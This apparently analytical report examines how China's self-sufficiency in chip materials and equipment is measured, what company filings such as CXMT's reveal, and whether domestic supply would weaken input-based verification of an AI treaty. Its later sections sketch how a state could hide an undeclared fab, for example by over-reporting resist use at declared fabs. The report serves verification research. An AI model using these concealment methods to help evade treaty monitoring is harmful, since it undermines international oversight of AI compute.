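| i-line | Chinese company | 400 | $100 | $40,000 |
| KrF | Japanese-owned plant in China | 200 | $300 | $60,000 |
| ArF | Imported from Japan | 400 | $1,000 | $400,000 |

By volume, 60% of the fab's resist was made in China. Chinese-owned companies supplied 40% of the volume but only 8% of the value. All three rates are correct, but a reader couldn't tell from them that the fab has no Chinese ArF resist.

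China's self-sufficiency in wafers is much lower by value than by volume, because Chinese companies sell 300 mm wafers at about half the world average price. If Bernstein's 50% means that Chinese companies supply half the wafers Chinese fabs buy, and those wafers sell for half the price of imported ones, their share by value is only 33%.

Measuring self-sufficiency by production capacity usually gives the highest rate. Sanfu's plant alone could have met all of China's demand for the gas dichlorosilane in 2024, but Chinese output was only 31% of what the country used. China's share of world capacity is a different measure that a reader could easily mistake for a self-sufficiency rate. The Deep Dive's *China Moves to Lock Down the Wafer Supply Chain* (2026) reports a Bernstein estimate that China's share of world wafer capacity rose from 3% in 2020 to 32% in 2026.

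A self-sufficiency rate for "photoresist" is nearly useless for judging chip fabs unless it excludes display materials, because display sales can be much larger than chip sales. In 2025, Yoke earned 1.96 billion yuan from display resist and related chemicals, and Red Avenue earned 402 million yuan from display resist. Adding these to the chip resist sales of Kempur and Crystal Clear would raise the total almost sixfold.

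Self-sufficiency rates also depend on whether suppliers are classified by ownership or location. Yoke's South Korean precursors count as Chinese only by ownership, while gas from Japanese-owned plants in China counts only by location. Likewise, for chips, the 33% rate for 2024 that TrendForce quotes from Nikkei counts only chips from Chinese companies, and would be higher if it included foreign-owned fabs in China.

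Writers also repeat old numbers as if they were new. 张立群 and 李祥高 put Anji's share of the world slurry market at about 5% in 2025. Anji reports its share as about 8%, 11% and 13% over the latest three years. It also has around half of the Chinese slurry market, so an author can make it look small by quoting its world share instead.

Even the size of the market is uncertain. Liao puts Chinese demand for semiconductor materials at $20.5 billion in 2024, while the regional figures in Evertiq imply only about $13.9 billion. For the same domestic sales, the self-sufficiency rate would be about a third lower using Liao's total.

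One table in 余 and 范 mislabels KFMI's 2.85 billion yuan of sputtering-target sales as silicon wafer revenue. Adding it to NSIG's and Eswin's combined wafer sales would inflate the total by 45%. Their figure for Kempur's full-year resist sales is also lower than the 290 million yuan that China Post Securities gave for Red Avenue's first nine months, perhaps because Red Avenue sells some resist through units other than Kempur. China Post's 60 listed "electronic materials" companies had combined revenue of 119 billion yuan. Dividing that by the size of China's chip materials market would give a self-sufficiency rate of 107%, mainly because many of these companies also sell other products, such as display chemicals and circuit-board resins.

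### Chipmaking equipment: 23.2% or 35%?

Analysts have studied the domestic share of China's chipmaking equipment more closely than that of its materials, but their estimates still differ by about 12 percentage points. Yole Group, a French research company, estimates the share at 23.2% for 2025, up from 8% in 2021, in *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase*. The China Semiconductor Industry Association estimates 35%. China's equipment market was worth $49.3 billion in 2025, so if both rates measured spending, the gap would be worth almost $6 billion.

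The 23% and 35% figures apparently measure different things. Chinese toolmakers received about 23% of what Chinese chipmakers spent on new equipment in 2025, according to 이 (2026), *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, a South Korean trade newspaper's account of data from the Chinese research company JW Insights. The 35% is the Chinese-made share of the machines installed in fabs. Wang (2026), *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, also defines it this way, and both articles put that installed share at 25% a year earlier.

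This explains most of the gap, because Chinese machines are cheaper and fabs still buy the most expensive ones abroad. But 이 describes the 35% as covering the machines already in the fabs, including those bought in earlier years, and that is hard to believe. If the year's new machines made up a fifth of the total, the Chinese share of them would have to be f, where

0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × f = 35%

That gives f = 75%. If Chinese machines made up three-quarters of the new machines but only 23% of the spending, the average Chinese machine would cost a tenth as much as the average foreign one. If the 35% instead covers only machines installed during 2025, the average Chinese machine would cost a little over half as much, which is far more plausible.

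Other equipment figures fit the lower rate. The research company MIR finds that 21% of chipmaking equipment by purchase value was Chinese in 2025, compared with 36% of packaging and testing equipment (cited in 芯智讯, 2026, *国产化率四年翻倍，日本半导体设备巨头在华“失速”*). An average of the two would be close to Yole's figure, depending on how much weight packaging gets.

The association's breakdown by type of machine is less convincing. According to van Gerven, the association puts the domestic share of lithography equipment at 18%, but 芯智讯, citing the same association, calls the share extremely low. The 18% might include simple machines for packaging or old chips, but Chinese companies can't be supplying 18% of the machines that SMIC uses to print its finest layers.

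### Who benefits from a high or low figure?

Brokers benefit when the self-sufficiency rate is low now and expected to rise steeply, because that leaves the most room for share prices to grow. Founder Securities and 余 and 范 both point investors to several of the same suppliers. This incentive is a reason to doubt Founder's claim that Chinese resist makers have reached a "golden window", but not to reject the association's figures, which Founder only passed on.

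Suppliers may want to report a low share for China as a whole and a high one for themselves. A low national share supports requests for subsidies or import duties, and Li (2026), in *China's up to 99.2% anti-dumping duty on Japan DCS*, expects the dichlorosilane duty to help local suppliers win orders. A high share for the company reassures investors and fabs. In its annual report, for example, Dinglong describes Chinese resist production as small but its own supply as stable. State media can avoid an awkward figure by leaving it out, as when Ma, in the state newspaper China Daily, reports "significant progress" on photoresist.

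Industry groups outside China can also gain from a high figure. Financial News' *China's Semiconductor Equipment Self-Reliance Exceeds 35%* (2026) presents the rate as a threat to South Korea, contrasting it with a domestic share of around 20% in South Korean fabs and warning that South Korean toolmakers could lose export sales. Such a comparison would help those toolmakers ask for government support. In Washington, companies that want to sell to China can cite high figures to argue that export controls have backfired, while supporters of controls can cite low ones to argue that China is still vulnerable.

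Audited revenue is the measure least prone to these problems, because a company can be prosecuted for inventing sales but not for using a generous definition of "localized".

### Forecasts and earlier targets

Few forecasts give dates for individual materials, and many of those dates are for the start of production rather than the end of imports. For comparison, the table includes Yole's forecast for equipment and a forecast for advanced chips from *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand* (Li, 2026).

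| Product | Forecast or target | Source | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sputtering targets | 70% Chinese by 2020 | Government goal, cited by KFMI | Missed |
| 300 mm wafers | Over 70% Chinese in 2026 | Government goal, in KrASIA | Close, if counted by volume |
| Photoresist | 40% Chinese by 2026 | Press reports, in TrendForce | Probably 10–15% |
| Masks for 28 nm chips | From 2027; about 2030 | Jingrui; implied by Longtu's schedule | Not yet in production |
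| Coatings used with resist | Made in Jiangsu by 2030 | Nissan Chemical | Planned, for older chips |
| Resist materials for advanced nodes | Mass production by 2031 | Xuzhou B&C | First sales growing |
| Chipmaking equipment | 39% Chinese by 2030 | Yole Group | 23.2% in 2025 |
| Advanced chips | 66% self-sufficiency by 2035 | Li | No comparable figure |

The wafer target is the most believable of the official ones. Nikkei's sources call it an unspoken mandate for chipmakers and expect China to meet it, though they admit other self-sufficiency goals have fallen short. Eswin says its wafers have become the default choice for new Chinese fabs. Its monthly sales had risen by about half from their 2025 average by July, judging by the figure in DIGITIMES's *China's Xi'an Eswin tops 1 million monthly 12-inch wafer sales and output* (2026).

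Supplying 70% of what mainland fabs can process would take about 2.25 million wafers a month, 250,000 more than NSIG, Eswin and Lion can make together. Zhongxin and TCL Zhonghuan could supply the rest, though exports would make the target harder to reach. But fabs could also meet the 70% target by buying Chinese test wafers and ordinary grades while importing their best wafers. KrASIA reports that some advanced chips will still need foreign wafers.

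China's earlier goals have been poor predictions. It missed its 70% goals for both chips and sputtering targets, which are one of its strongest materials. Such goals may still help direct money and put pressure on fabs.

Brokers' forecasts are harder to test because they seldom give a date. In January 2025, Dongguan Securities (2025) wrote that foreign restrictions were speeding up the replacement of imported materials. In November 2026, *海外禁售加码 国产半导体材料放量窗口打开* (中财网, 2026) summarised brokers' reports that made much the same argument. They said leading suppliers had passed fabs' tests and won small orders, and that further gains would depend on consistent batches and reliable delivery. This description of the industry is accurate, but would have been nearly as accurate two years earlier.

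### When could fabs manage without imports?

Past growth is a better guide. 余 and 范 list suppliers' sales by product since 2018:

| Product | Sales in 2018, million yuan | Sales in 2025, million yuan | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinglong's polishing pads | 3 | 1,091 | 132% |
| Anji's slurries | 205 | 2,040 | 39% |
| Kempur's chip resist | 79 | 269 | 19% |
| Crystal Clear's resist | 84 | 223 | 15% |

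Dinglong's pads show how fast a Chinese supplier can replace imports once fabs trust it. The company's share of the Chinese market rose from about 1% in 2019 to 38.5% in 2025. If Chinese suppliers of KrF resist followed the same path from their present 3%, they would have around 40% of the market by about 2030.

Resist has grown much more slowly. Raising its share from 3% to 40% would take a thirteenfold increase, even if the market didn't grow. At Kempur's past growth rate of 19% a year, that would take 15 years, until about 2040. At 60%, the rate at which Red Avenue's semiconductor materials grew in the first half of 2026, it would take five or six years. The faster rate is the better guide because fabs now adapt their processes to Chinese resist and the new plants are ready. However, few companies sustain 60% growth for long.

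A 40% share would mean that several Chinese resists had passed fabs' tests for many layers, and that suppliers could expand if foreign deliveries stopped. Fabs would probably keep importing as long as they were allowed to, since a second supplier is useful and some foreign products would still be better. China will therefore be able to do without imports well before it stops buying them, if it ever does.

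**Mature chips.** Fabs that make chips at 90 nm and above could probably do without imports before 2030. They rely heavily on i-line resist, the type Chinese suppliers have developed furthest, and China is fairly strong in ordinary wafers, acids, common gases, slurries and targets. At 65–28 nm, fabs also need KrF, dry ArF and some immersion resist, as well as masks that Chinese merchant suppliers don't yet sell in volume. Ending imports for these nodes seems realistic in the early 2030s. Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, notes that Chinese contract chipmakers already run full and profitable lines at mature nodes, but that gaps remain in lithography, measurement and the leading edge. Those profits show that China can compete in mature chips, but the lines still use imported materials.

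**7 nm chips.** An average rate is especially misleading here, because a fab with 95% of its materials still can't finish a wafer. To make these chips without imports, SMIC would need Chinese sources of immersion resist, high-end mask blanks, the purest hexafluorobutadiene, the best wafers, several precursors and various formulated cleaners. Suppose there are ten such materials, and each has an 80% chance of having an approved Chinese source by 2031. If those chances were independent, the chance of having all ten would be 11%. At 95% each, it would be 60%.

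The chances are correlated, because the same state money and the same willing fabs help every supplier, so the true odds of success are better than that. Yoke, for example, moved its precursor lines in Jiangsu into trial volume production in 2025, after Chinese customers had tested the products. Xuzhou B&C's goal for advanced resist materials is 2031, and a fab would then need time to approve the finished resists. A fab that wants to keep its yields could therefore plausibly switch to Chinese materials in the mid-2030s. Under an embargo, SMIC might produce some 7 nm chips from Chinese materials years earlier, with far more scrap. In either case, some of the Chinese materials might still depend on imported ingredients.

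**EUV-class chips.** China published its first standard for testing EUV resist in October 2025, according to TrendForce, but that is a very early step. China could reach Li's forecast of 66% self-sufficiency in advanced chips by 2035 without making its own EUV materials, because its fabs can make 7 nm and even 5 nm chips with DUV machines, and they could still be importing the materials for those chips. An EUV resist maker in China would also face years of customer tests, as the ArF resist makers did, and it can't start them until a Chinese fab has a working EUV machine.

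## What do company filings reveal about fab activity?

Chinese stock-market filings can show how fast a listed chipmaker is growing, but they are too coarse to reveal a small undeclared fab. The memory maker CXMT, which has three fabs in Hefei and Beijing, published its spending on wafers, photoresist and gases before it listed in Shanghai in July 2026. It did not disclose how many wafers it bought, who sold them or how much came from abroad.

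### What companies have to publish

A company that wants to list in Shanghai publishes a prospectus covering about three years of its business. The prospectus describes the company's capacity, output and sales, its main raw materials and their prices, and its largest customers and suppliers. The exchange then sends the company written questions and publishes the answers. It also questions companies that are already listed, and has asked NSIG about its losses.

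A listed company must publish an annual report within four months of the end of the year. The report breaks down sales and costs by product and gives the volumes made, sold and left in stock. It also covers inventories, large construction projects, and the combined share of sales to the five largest customers and of purchases from the five largest suppliers. It doesn't have to list purchases of each material, so the most detailed account of what a fab buys usually appears only once, in the prospectus. Half-year reports contain less and don't have to be audited, and CXMT's half-year report (2026) was unaudited.

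A Chinese company's annual report usually doesn't have to name customers or suppliers. Under rules in force since July 2025, a listed company must withhold state secrets and may withhold commercial secrets, including information about its customers and suppliers. It can replace a name with a code or merge several figures into one total. It must record what it withheld as a commercial secret and send the record to the securities regulator and the exchange, which lets Chinese officials, but not foreign readers, see what is missing from the report.

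### What CXMT bought

CXMT's draft prospectus (2025) divides the company's purchases into six categories, which totaled 11.4 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) in 2024. Nearly half went on spare parts for machines. The "chemicals" category probably combines acids, precursors and slurries, so a reader can't tell how much CXMT spent on slurry. The wafer figure covers only wafers that become chips, and the gas figure leaves out bulk gases such as nitrogen.

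The prospectus gives no quantities for these materials, but it includes a price index that starts at 100 in 2022. Dividing spending by the index shows how the volume changed. For electricity, CXMT published the quantity.

| | Spending in 2024, million yuan | Price in 2024 (2022 = 100) | Volume in 2024 (2022 = 100) | Volume in first half of 2025, annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production wafers | 853 | 66 | 197 | 174 |
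| Photoresist | 1,075 | 87 | 176 | 217 |
| Chemicals | 3,462 | 84 | 241 | 337 |
| Specialty gases | 482 | 65 | 208 | 259 |
| Sputtering targets | 168 | 81 | 260 | 419 |
| Electricity | 2,010 | 98 | 234 | 303 |

CXMT therefore bought about twice as many production wafers in 2024 as in 2022. The volume of memory it sold grew 3.3-fold over the same period, or 82% a year, according to CXMT's first reply to the exchange (2025). The gap probably comes mostly from denser chips and better yields, which give more memory per wafer. Estimating wafer starts from memory sales would have badly overstated their growth.

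Revenue is an even worse measure of fab activity because it changes with prices. CXMT's audited accounts (2026) show that revenue rose by 156% in 2025, while its cost of goods sold rose by only 60%. In the first quarter of 2026, revenue was eight times its level a year earlier. *DRAM龙头过会 多元资本合力托举国产存储* (王, 2026) attributes that increase to rapidly rising DRAM prices.

Wafer purchases can also be a poor guide to fab activity. In the first half of 2025, CXMT bought wafers 12% more slowly than in 2024, but it used electricity 30% faster, and its fabs ran at 94.6% of capacity, up from 92.5%. It was most likely using up wafers it had bought earlier. According to the reply to the exchange, CXMT stockpiled key materials to protect its supply. Its stock of raw materials, which includes spare parts, grew by about 2 billion yuan in 2024, roughly a sixth of that year's purchases.

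CXMT's wafer spending also allows a rough estimate of its output. If it paid between 380 yuan per wafer, NSIG's average price, and about 690 yuan, the world average, its 853 million yuan bought between 1.2 and 2.2 million wafers, or 103,000 to 187,000 a month. CXMT disclosed the percentage of its capacity in use but not the capacity itself in wafers, which would have settled the question. SMIC publishes its own capacity every quarter, converted to 200 mm wafers.

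### Who sold it?

CXMT identifies its main suppliers only by letter. Supplier A sold it 898 million yuan of goods in 2024, mainly chemicals, which would be about a quarter of its chemicals spending. Supplier I sold it 322 million yuan of wafers in 2023. That could be 46% of CXMT's spending on production wafers that year, or less if some were test wafers. The five largest suppliers accounted for only 24–31% of purchases in any period, so most suppliers don't appear.

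The letters that CXMT uses in place of materials suppliers' names stay the same from year to year and in its reply to the exchange, so a reader can follow one supplier's sales over time. In a list of companies it had paid in advance, CXMT named a construction contractor and a Beijing water company but identified the materials suppliers only by letter. The prospectus also gives the floor area of a silane station in Hefei (318 square metres).

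The filings don't give the foreign share of purchases. CXMT told the exchange that domestic suppliers' share of its raw materials had kept rising, but it gave no number. Other companies' accounts give a rough indication for photoresist. CXMT was buying resist at a rate of about 1.3 billion yuan a year in early 2025. Kempur and Crystal Clear, two of the largest Chinese sellers, together sold only 492 million yuan of resist to all their customers in the whole year. Unless CXMT counts a lot of Chinese-made coatings as resist, most of its resist must have come from foreign companies.

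Only one of the 13 questions in the exchange's first letter was about purchases and inventories. The exchange asked why spending had changed and whether the main suppliers had changed, but it didn't ask for quantities or countries of origin. CXMT's second reply (2025) answers five more questions, such as who controls the company and how it accounts for research, but none about materials. This is reasonable because the exchange's job is to protect investors, who need to know whether CXMT depends too heavily on one supplier but not how many litres of resist it uses.

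These figures come from the December 2025 draft. CXMT published a final prospectus on 22 July 2026, and its shares began trading five days later.

### From slurry sales to wafer starts

An outsider could also start from a supplier's accounts. A fab uses slurry each time it polishes a wafer, so

W = R / (p × v × n)

where W is the number of wafers started in a year, R is what the fab spends on slurry, p is the price per litre, v is the litres used per polish, and n is the number of polishes per wafer.

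The example fab from earlier sections starts 20,000 wafers a month and uses 0.2 litres for each of 30 polishes. At an assumed price of 45 yuan a litre, it would spend about 65 million yuan ($9 million) a year. Suppose an outsider learns that sum from a filing but has to guess the other three terms. These ranges are illustrative:

| Term | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Price per litre, yuan | 30 | 60 |
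| Litres per polish | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Polishes per wafer | 20 | 40 |

The fab starts about 7,500 wafers a month if all three guesses are at the high end, and about 60,000 if all three are at the low end. Each guess is uncertain by a factor of two, so together they make the answer uncertain by a factor of eight.

That is a little pessimistic, because three independent guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the likely range spans a factor of about 2^√3, or 3.3. That gives 12,000 to 39,000 wafers a month, which is still too wide a range for an outsider to tell a small fab from a medium-sized one.

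The formula also assumes that the fab buys all its slurry from one company. If that company supplies only half, the formula gives half the true output. Adding a second slurry maker's sales would correct that error, but the outsider would still be guessing how much slurry each wafer needs. A pad maker's figures have a similar weakness, since pads also wear out with each polish.

A wafer maker's figures help much more, because each wafer start uses exactly one blank wafer. Suppose a wafer maker reports selling the same fab 132 million yuan of production wafers a year. At 400–700 yuan each, the fab starts between 16,000 and 27,500 wafers a month. The slurry estimate narrows this range only slightly, to roughly 16,000–27,000, so it is mainly useful as a check. If the slurry estimate were 50,000 wafers a month, the fab would probably also be buying wafers from another supplier.

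Filings rarely link a sale to a particular fab. To find an undeclared fab, a verifier would have to subtract the declared fabs' expected purchases from a supplier's total sales. Anji sold 2.04 billion yuan of slurry in 2025, and the example fab's 65 million would be about 3% of that. If the verifier knew the declared fabs' purchases to within 10%, the estimate could be off by about 200 million yuan. An undeclared fab that bought only from Anji would need to start more than 60,000 wafers a month for its purchases to exceed that error.

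Published wafer counts would only partly solve the problem. NSIG and Eswin sold 14.5 million 300 mm wafers in 2025, and the example fab's 240,000 would be less than 2% of them. Exports, test wafers and changes in customers' stocks could easily hide that many.

### Could a company hide its sales?

The estimates above assume that nobody is trying to mislead the reader. A supplier could conceal sales to an undeclared fab without falsifying its accounts by selling to a trading company, which would then appear as the customer. The supplier's total revenue would still include the sale, but the filing would not show where the material went. This would not look suspicious, since intermediaries are common in the chip trade. CXMT, for example, made 86% of its sales through distributors in 2024.

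A fab could hide more of its activity by buying from an unlisted supplier. Unlisted Chinese companies file a yearly report with the market regulator, but they can keep their revenue private. A state-owned chemical company could set up an unlisted plant to serve one fab, and the plant's sales might never appear separately in any public document. If the parent company were listed, its consolidated accounts would include the plant's revenue, but probably merged with revenue from other products.

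Outright fraud is riskier because auditors check sales. Deloitte's Chinese firm, which audits CXMT, checked samples of the company's chip sales against orders, invoices, delivery records and, where relevant, customs declarations. It also contacted customers and reviewed the results of stock counts. But auditors test whether a company's accounts are accurate enough for investors. They wouldn't look for another company's fab, and 65 million yuan is a small sum in the accounts of a company the size of Anji.

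Even accurate filings are published months after the activity they describe. CXMT's draft prospectus came out in December 2025, but its latest purchasing data covered the six months to June. In a normal year, a supplier that delivers slurry in January might not have to report that year's sales volume until April of the following year, 15 months later. CXMT says its products take five to six months to make, so a fab could have sold several batches of chips by then.

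Companies may also publish less once they know that foreign governments are reading their filings. SMIC used to break down its revenue by process node, which let outsiders follow its progress in advanced chips. It stopped in 2022, after the United States put it on the Entity List, and now breaks revenue down by wafer size. SMIC may have had other reasons, but the change removed the information that export-control officials would want. A treaty verifier who relied openly on filings would give suppliers a similar reason to merge product lines or reshuffle the letters they use in place of customers' names.

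### From customs records to Chinese filings

When a fab switches from a Japanese resist to a Chinese one, the foreign invoices and customs entries stop, but the sale becomes part of a Chinese company's revenue. Localization therefore creates some new public information.

Company filings sometimes give better information than customs statistics. NSIG reports how many 300 mm wafers it sells, and PERIC reports how many tonnes of nitrogen trifluoride it makes, whereas customs statistics combine dichlorosilane with other chemicals. Investors also push companies to explain falling prices or idle plants, which customs forms don't require.

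But the Chinese government controls this information. It writes the disclosure rules, decides what counts as a state secret and holds the records of what companies have withheld. It could legally order every chip supplier to stop publishing volumes, but it can't change Japanese customs records.

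## Would a fully domestic materials base end input-based verification?

If China made all its own chip materials, a verifier could learn almost nothing about its chip output from foreign invoices and customs records. The verifier could still use materials as evidence, but only if China let inspectors count them at Chinese suppliers. Foreign records could also miss an undeclared fab long before China stops importing materials, because Chinese suppliers would only need to make enough for that fab.

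### What the treaty proposals say about inputs

Proposals for verifying an AI treaty mostly focus on where finished AI chips are and what they compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers materials in one row of a long table of possible methods. Under that method, intelligence agencies and an international body would track the major parts of the chip supply chain, from raw materials to EUV machines and clean-room components. Scher and Thiergart rate the idea as moderately feasible within one to three years and leave the details to future work.

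They also doubt that raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. This doubt is reasonable because a 7 nm phone processor needs the same immersion resist as a 7 nm AI chip. Resist purchases can at best show how many advanced wafers a country makes. A verifier would need other evidence to learn which chips are on them.

Scher and Thiergart think that secretly building a chip supply chain would be very difficult, and that whistleblowers might be enough to expose one. That is probably right for a country starting from nothing. But China is building its supply chain openly, for commercial and strategic reasons, so it would only have to hide the fab it supplies.

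*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Under Article VI, a technical body would coordinate monitoring of AI chip plants and "key inputs to chip production", partly to stop anyone from setting up an unmonitored supply chain. The notes on the article name just one such input, EUV machines. The draft's definition of chipmaking equipment lists tools for lithography, deposition, etching, measurement, testing and packaging, but no materials. Transfers of this equipment, even between members, would need approval from both Washington and Beijing, while resist and wafers could move freely. A still unwritten annex could add more inputs.

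EUV machines would be a good input to monitor for a secret copy of a TSMC fab, but a poor one for China, where SMIC makes 7 nm chips without them. The draft mentions China's emerging supply chain as a caveat but still describes monitoring as quite feasible. An earlier list of options from the same institute, by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, is more specific about materials and names silicon wafers. The draft also cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, a useful precedent that restricts listed precursor chemicals as well as finished weapons.

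*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking random samples of AI chips from manufacture to destruction, to make sure nobody is assembling them into a hidden cluster. This works only if the verifier knows where the fabs are, because chips from an undeclared fab would never enter the records. National intelligence, whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, three of the paper's six layers of verification, could still uncover such a fab.

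In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues separate verification methods that need the other country's cooperation from those that don't. They expect the latter, such as satellites and spying, to show only the broad outline of a country's activities, such as its investment in computing and power. They focus on AI chips because physical objects are easier to control than data or algorithms. Photoresist is physical too, but a fab uses it up, so an inspector who arrives a year later can't count it.

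### The estimate gets worse as the domestic share rises

Neither of the next two arguments comes from these proposals. The first is about using imports to estimate how many wafers a country starts:

W = M / [(1 − s) × u]

W is the number of wafer starts per year, M is the amount of a material the country imports, s is the share of the material used that comes from domestic suppliers, and u is the amount used per wafer.

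Take immersion resist at the example fab, which starts 20,000 wafers a month and uses 70 ml on each. The verifier sees the imports exactly and knows u, but has only a range for s:

| Actual domestic share | Imports, litres a year | Verifier's range for s | Estimated wafer starts a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15,960 | 2–8% | 19,400–20,700 |
| 50% | 8,400 | 45–55% | 18,200–22,200 |
| 90% | 1,680 | 80–95% | 10,000–40,000 |

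The highest estimate is about 7% above the lowest in the first row and four times the lowest in the last row. This is partly because the range for s is wider in the last row, but errors in s also matter more when s is high. Misjudging Chinese suppliers' share of the resist by one percentage point changes the answer by about 1% when that share is 5%, and by about 10% when it is 90%, because the verifier is then estimating the total from the small share they don't provide.

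Immersion resist is still close to the first row, and wafers are already near the second. Published self-sufficiency figures for chip materials are rarely good enough to narrow the range. The value of u is also uncertain, so even the first row is optimistic.

The formula also gives only a national total, so the error can easily be larger than the hidden fab's share of it, as with company filings. A fab that buys only Chinese materials adds nothing to M.

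### A hidden fab needs only its own supply

The second argument is more damaging to input-based verification. China's self-sufficiency rate covers all of its fabs together, but a hidden fab can use only domestic materials while the other fabs use the imports.

Suppose China's declared fabs use 100 tonnes of a resist a year, of which Chinese suppliers make 5 tonnes and the other 95 are imported. If a hidden fab takes 2 tonnes from the Chinese suppliers, the declared fabs have to import 97 to keep running. The hidden fab imports nothing, and its only trace is a 2% rise in imports by companies that are allowed to buy the resist. If the Chinese suppliers make 7 tonnes instead of 5, they can supply both the hidden fab's 2 tonnes and the declared fabs' usual 5. Imports then don't rise at all, even though China still imports 95 of the 100 tonnes its declared fabs use.

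This has to be true of every indispensable material. If the hidden fab still needs one foreign product, a shipment from abroad can still reveal it. The fab can avoid that by stockpiling the product beforehand or by taking it from declared fabs. Suppose declared fabs process 100,000 wafers a month with an imported resist and report using 2.4 ml per coat when they use 2.0 ml. The difference would supply a hidden fab making 20,000 wafers a month. The verifier couldn't detect this from Japanese sales records unless it knew how much resist the declared fabs' machines actually dispense.

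The foreign product also needs to have few other buyers. China imports most of its helium and will probably continue to, but hospitals and laboratories use it too, so a small extra purchase would reveal little.

A hidden fab could also make far fewer than 20,000 wafers a month. At 2,000 a month, with 60 large chips on each wafer and 30% of them working, it would make 432,000 AI chips a year. If three of these equal one Nvidia H100, which Scher and colleagues use as their unit of computing capacity, a year's output would equal 144,000 H100s. Their draft bans unmonitored clusters equivalent to more than 16 H100s.

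Such a fab would use 1,680 litres of immersion resist a year, less than five litres a day. Dinglong's repeat order in June was more than twice that volume, though some of the order may have been KrF resist. The fab would also need 24,000 blank wafers, less than 0.2% of the 300 mm wafers that NSIG and Eswin sold in 2025.

A fab this small would be very uneconomical, because it would need nearly every kind of machine that a large one has. But a government that wanted secret AI chips might not care. Scher and Thiergart assume that a state might spend billions of dollars to get around a treaty.

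### Which imports would last longest?

The materials compare roughly as follows for a 7 nm fab hidden today. These judgements cover one fab's supply, so they are more favourable to China than the national figures.

| Material | Chinese supply for one hidden fab | How long the fab could store it | Value as a late signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion resist for the tightest layers | Enough plant, but no public proof of a working product for every layer | About a year | High |
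| Formulated cleaners and etchants | Available for some steps | Varies by recipe | Fairly high, but spread over many small sales |
| High-end mask blanks | Unproven | Years | Low after the first order |
| Hafnium and similar precursors | Some, from Yoke's new lines in Jiangsu | A year's supply fits in a few cylinders | Low |
| Hexafluorobutadiene at 5N | Probably enough, if Yuji's product is as pure as it claims | Long | Low |
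| Best logic wafers | Probably some, from NSIG | Long | Low |
| Slurry, common acids and gases, metal targets | Plenty | Varies | Very low |

For hexafluorobutadiene, the answer depends heavily on the size of the buyer. A foreign embargo on the purest grade would cause a serious shortage across China's fabs, but a single fab could need only about 3 tonnes a year, a tenth of the 30 tonnes that Yuji alone says it can make. This estimate assumes that the fab starts 20,000 logic wafers a month and that each wafer goes through 40 etching steps of 90 seconds, with the gas flowing at 30 cubic centimetres a minute. Each wafer would then take about 13 grams.

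Immersion resist is the best signal of a hidden fab late in localization. Chinese plants could already mix enough of it, but Chinese suppliers don't yet have recipes that work on every critical layer. Until they do, a hidden fab has to get some resist from a handful of foreign companies, and it has to keep buying because the resist expires. Once they have them, a verifier could look for imported resin and acid generators, which are harder to connect to a fab.

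Foreign cleaning mixtures, whose recipes are also hard to copy, would be the next best choice. But a fab may need only a small amount of each, several companies in several countries make them, and a declared fab could easily order a few extra drums.

Price and patents would delay a hidden fab's switch to Chinese materials less than an ordinary fab's. A hidden fab could ignore foreign patents, pay whatever the materials cost and throw away most of its chips. Low yield would waste money and wafers but wouldn't create a need for imports. Imports of foreign materials could therefore stop being a sign of a hidden fab years before the mid-2030s, when SMIC might plausibly run its normal 7 nm production on Chinese materials.

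A hidden fab would still have trouble developing an all-Chinese process without visits from suppliers' engineers. Copying one from a declared fab would be easier. The first declared production line to qualify Chinese products for every step would therefore be a better warning than any national localization percentage, even if the line were small and the rest of the country still bought Japanese photoresist.

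### Machines, power and people

Losing materials evidence would matter less if other evidence were strong, and lithography machines are the most promising source. A fab starting 20,000 wafers a month with 35 immersion layers makes 700,000 exposures a month. If each immersion machine averages 150 wafers an hour around the clock, that fab needs seven machines, while the small fab needs one.

Chinese toolmakers supply few, if any, of the machines that print SMIC's finest layers. ASML knows which customer it sold each machine to, and its engineers service many of them. A verifier could start from ASML's list of machines sold and ask to see every one. American and Soviet inspectors used serial numbers in a similar way to check that no missiles had gone missing. A missing lithography machine would be much easier to notice than five missing litres of resist a day.

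The evidence from machines is not permanent either. A machine already in China needs no new import licence, and a Chinese immersion machine good enough for 7 nm would make ASML's list incomplete. Foreign spare parts could help verification for a while, since machines keep needing them, but Chinese companies are replacing them too.

Electricity is a weaker clue. CXMT spent about 2 billion yuan on power in 2024. Assuming it paid 0.6 yuan per kilowatt-hour, the rough estimate of its wafer purchases implies 1,500 to 2,800 kilowatt-hours per wafer. A logic fab may differ, but at that rate one processing 20,000 wafers a month would draw roughly 40–75 megawatts. The small fab would draw 4–8 megawatts, which an ordinary factory could easily use.

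The chips would use far more power than the small fab. At 400 watts each, a year's output of 432,000 chips would draw about 170 megawatts, before cooling. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents, so a single large site would be hard to hide. The owner could instead spread the chips over many small sites. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to train large models this way with little loss of efficiency. If so, the data centres would be much harder to find.

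AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, and Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring its production. A hidden logic fab would have to divert memory from a declared producer or have a hidden memory fab too, which is a real obstacle regardless of where the resist comes from.

People are the other main source. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of experts could contribute to advanced AI development, chip design or chip manufacturing, and suggest tracking these experts. Some of SMIC's best lithography engineers would have to work at the hidden fab or train those who did, and their colleagues might notice. Baker and colleagues consider methods based on people simple and quick to set up but are unsure how well they work, because a government can choose a small, loyal group and watch it closely. That may be harder with a fab, which needs a larger group than most secret projects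 do.

### Monitoring from outside

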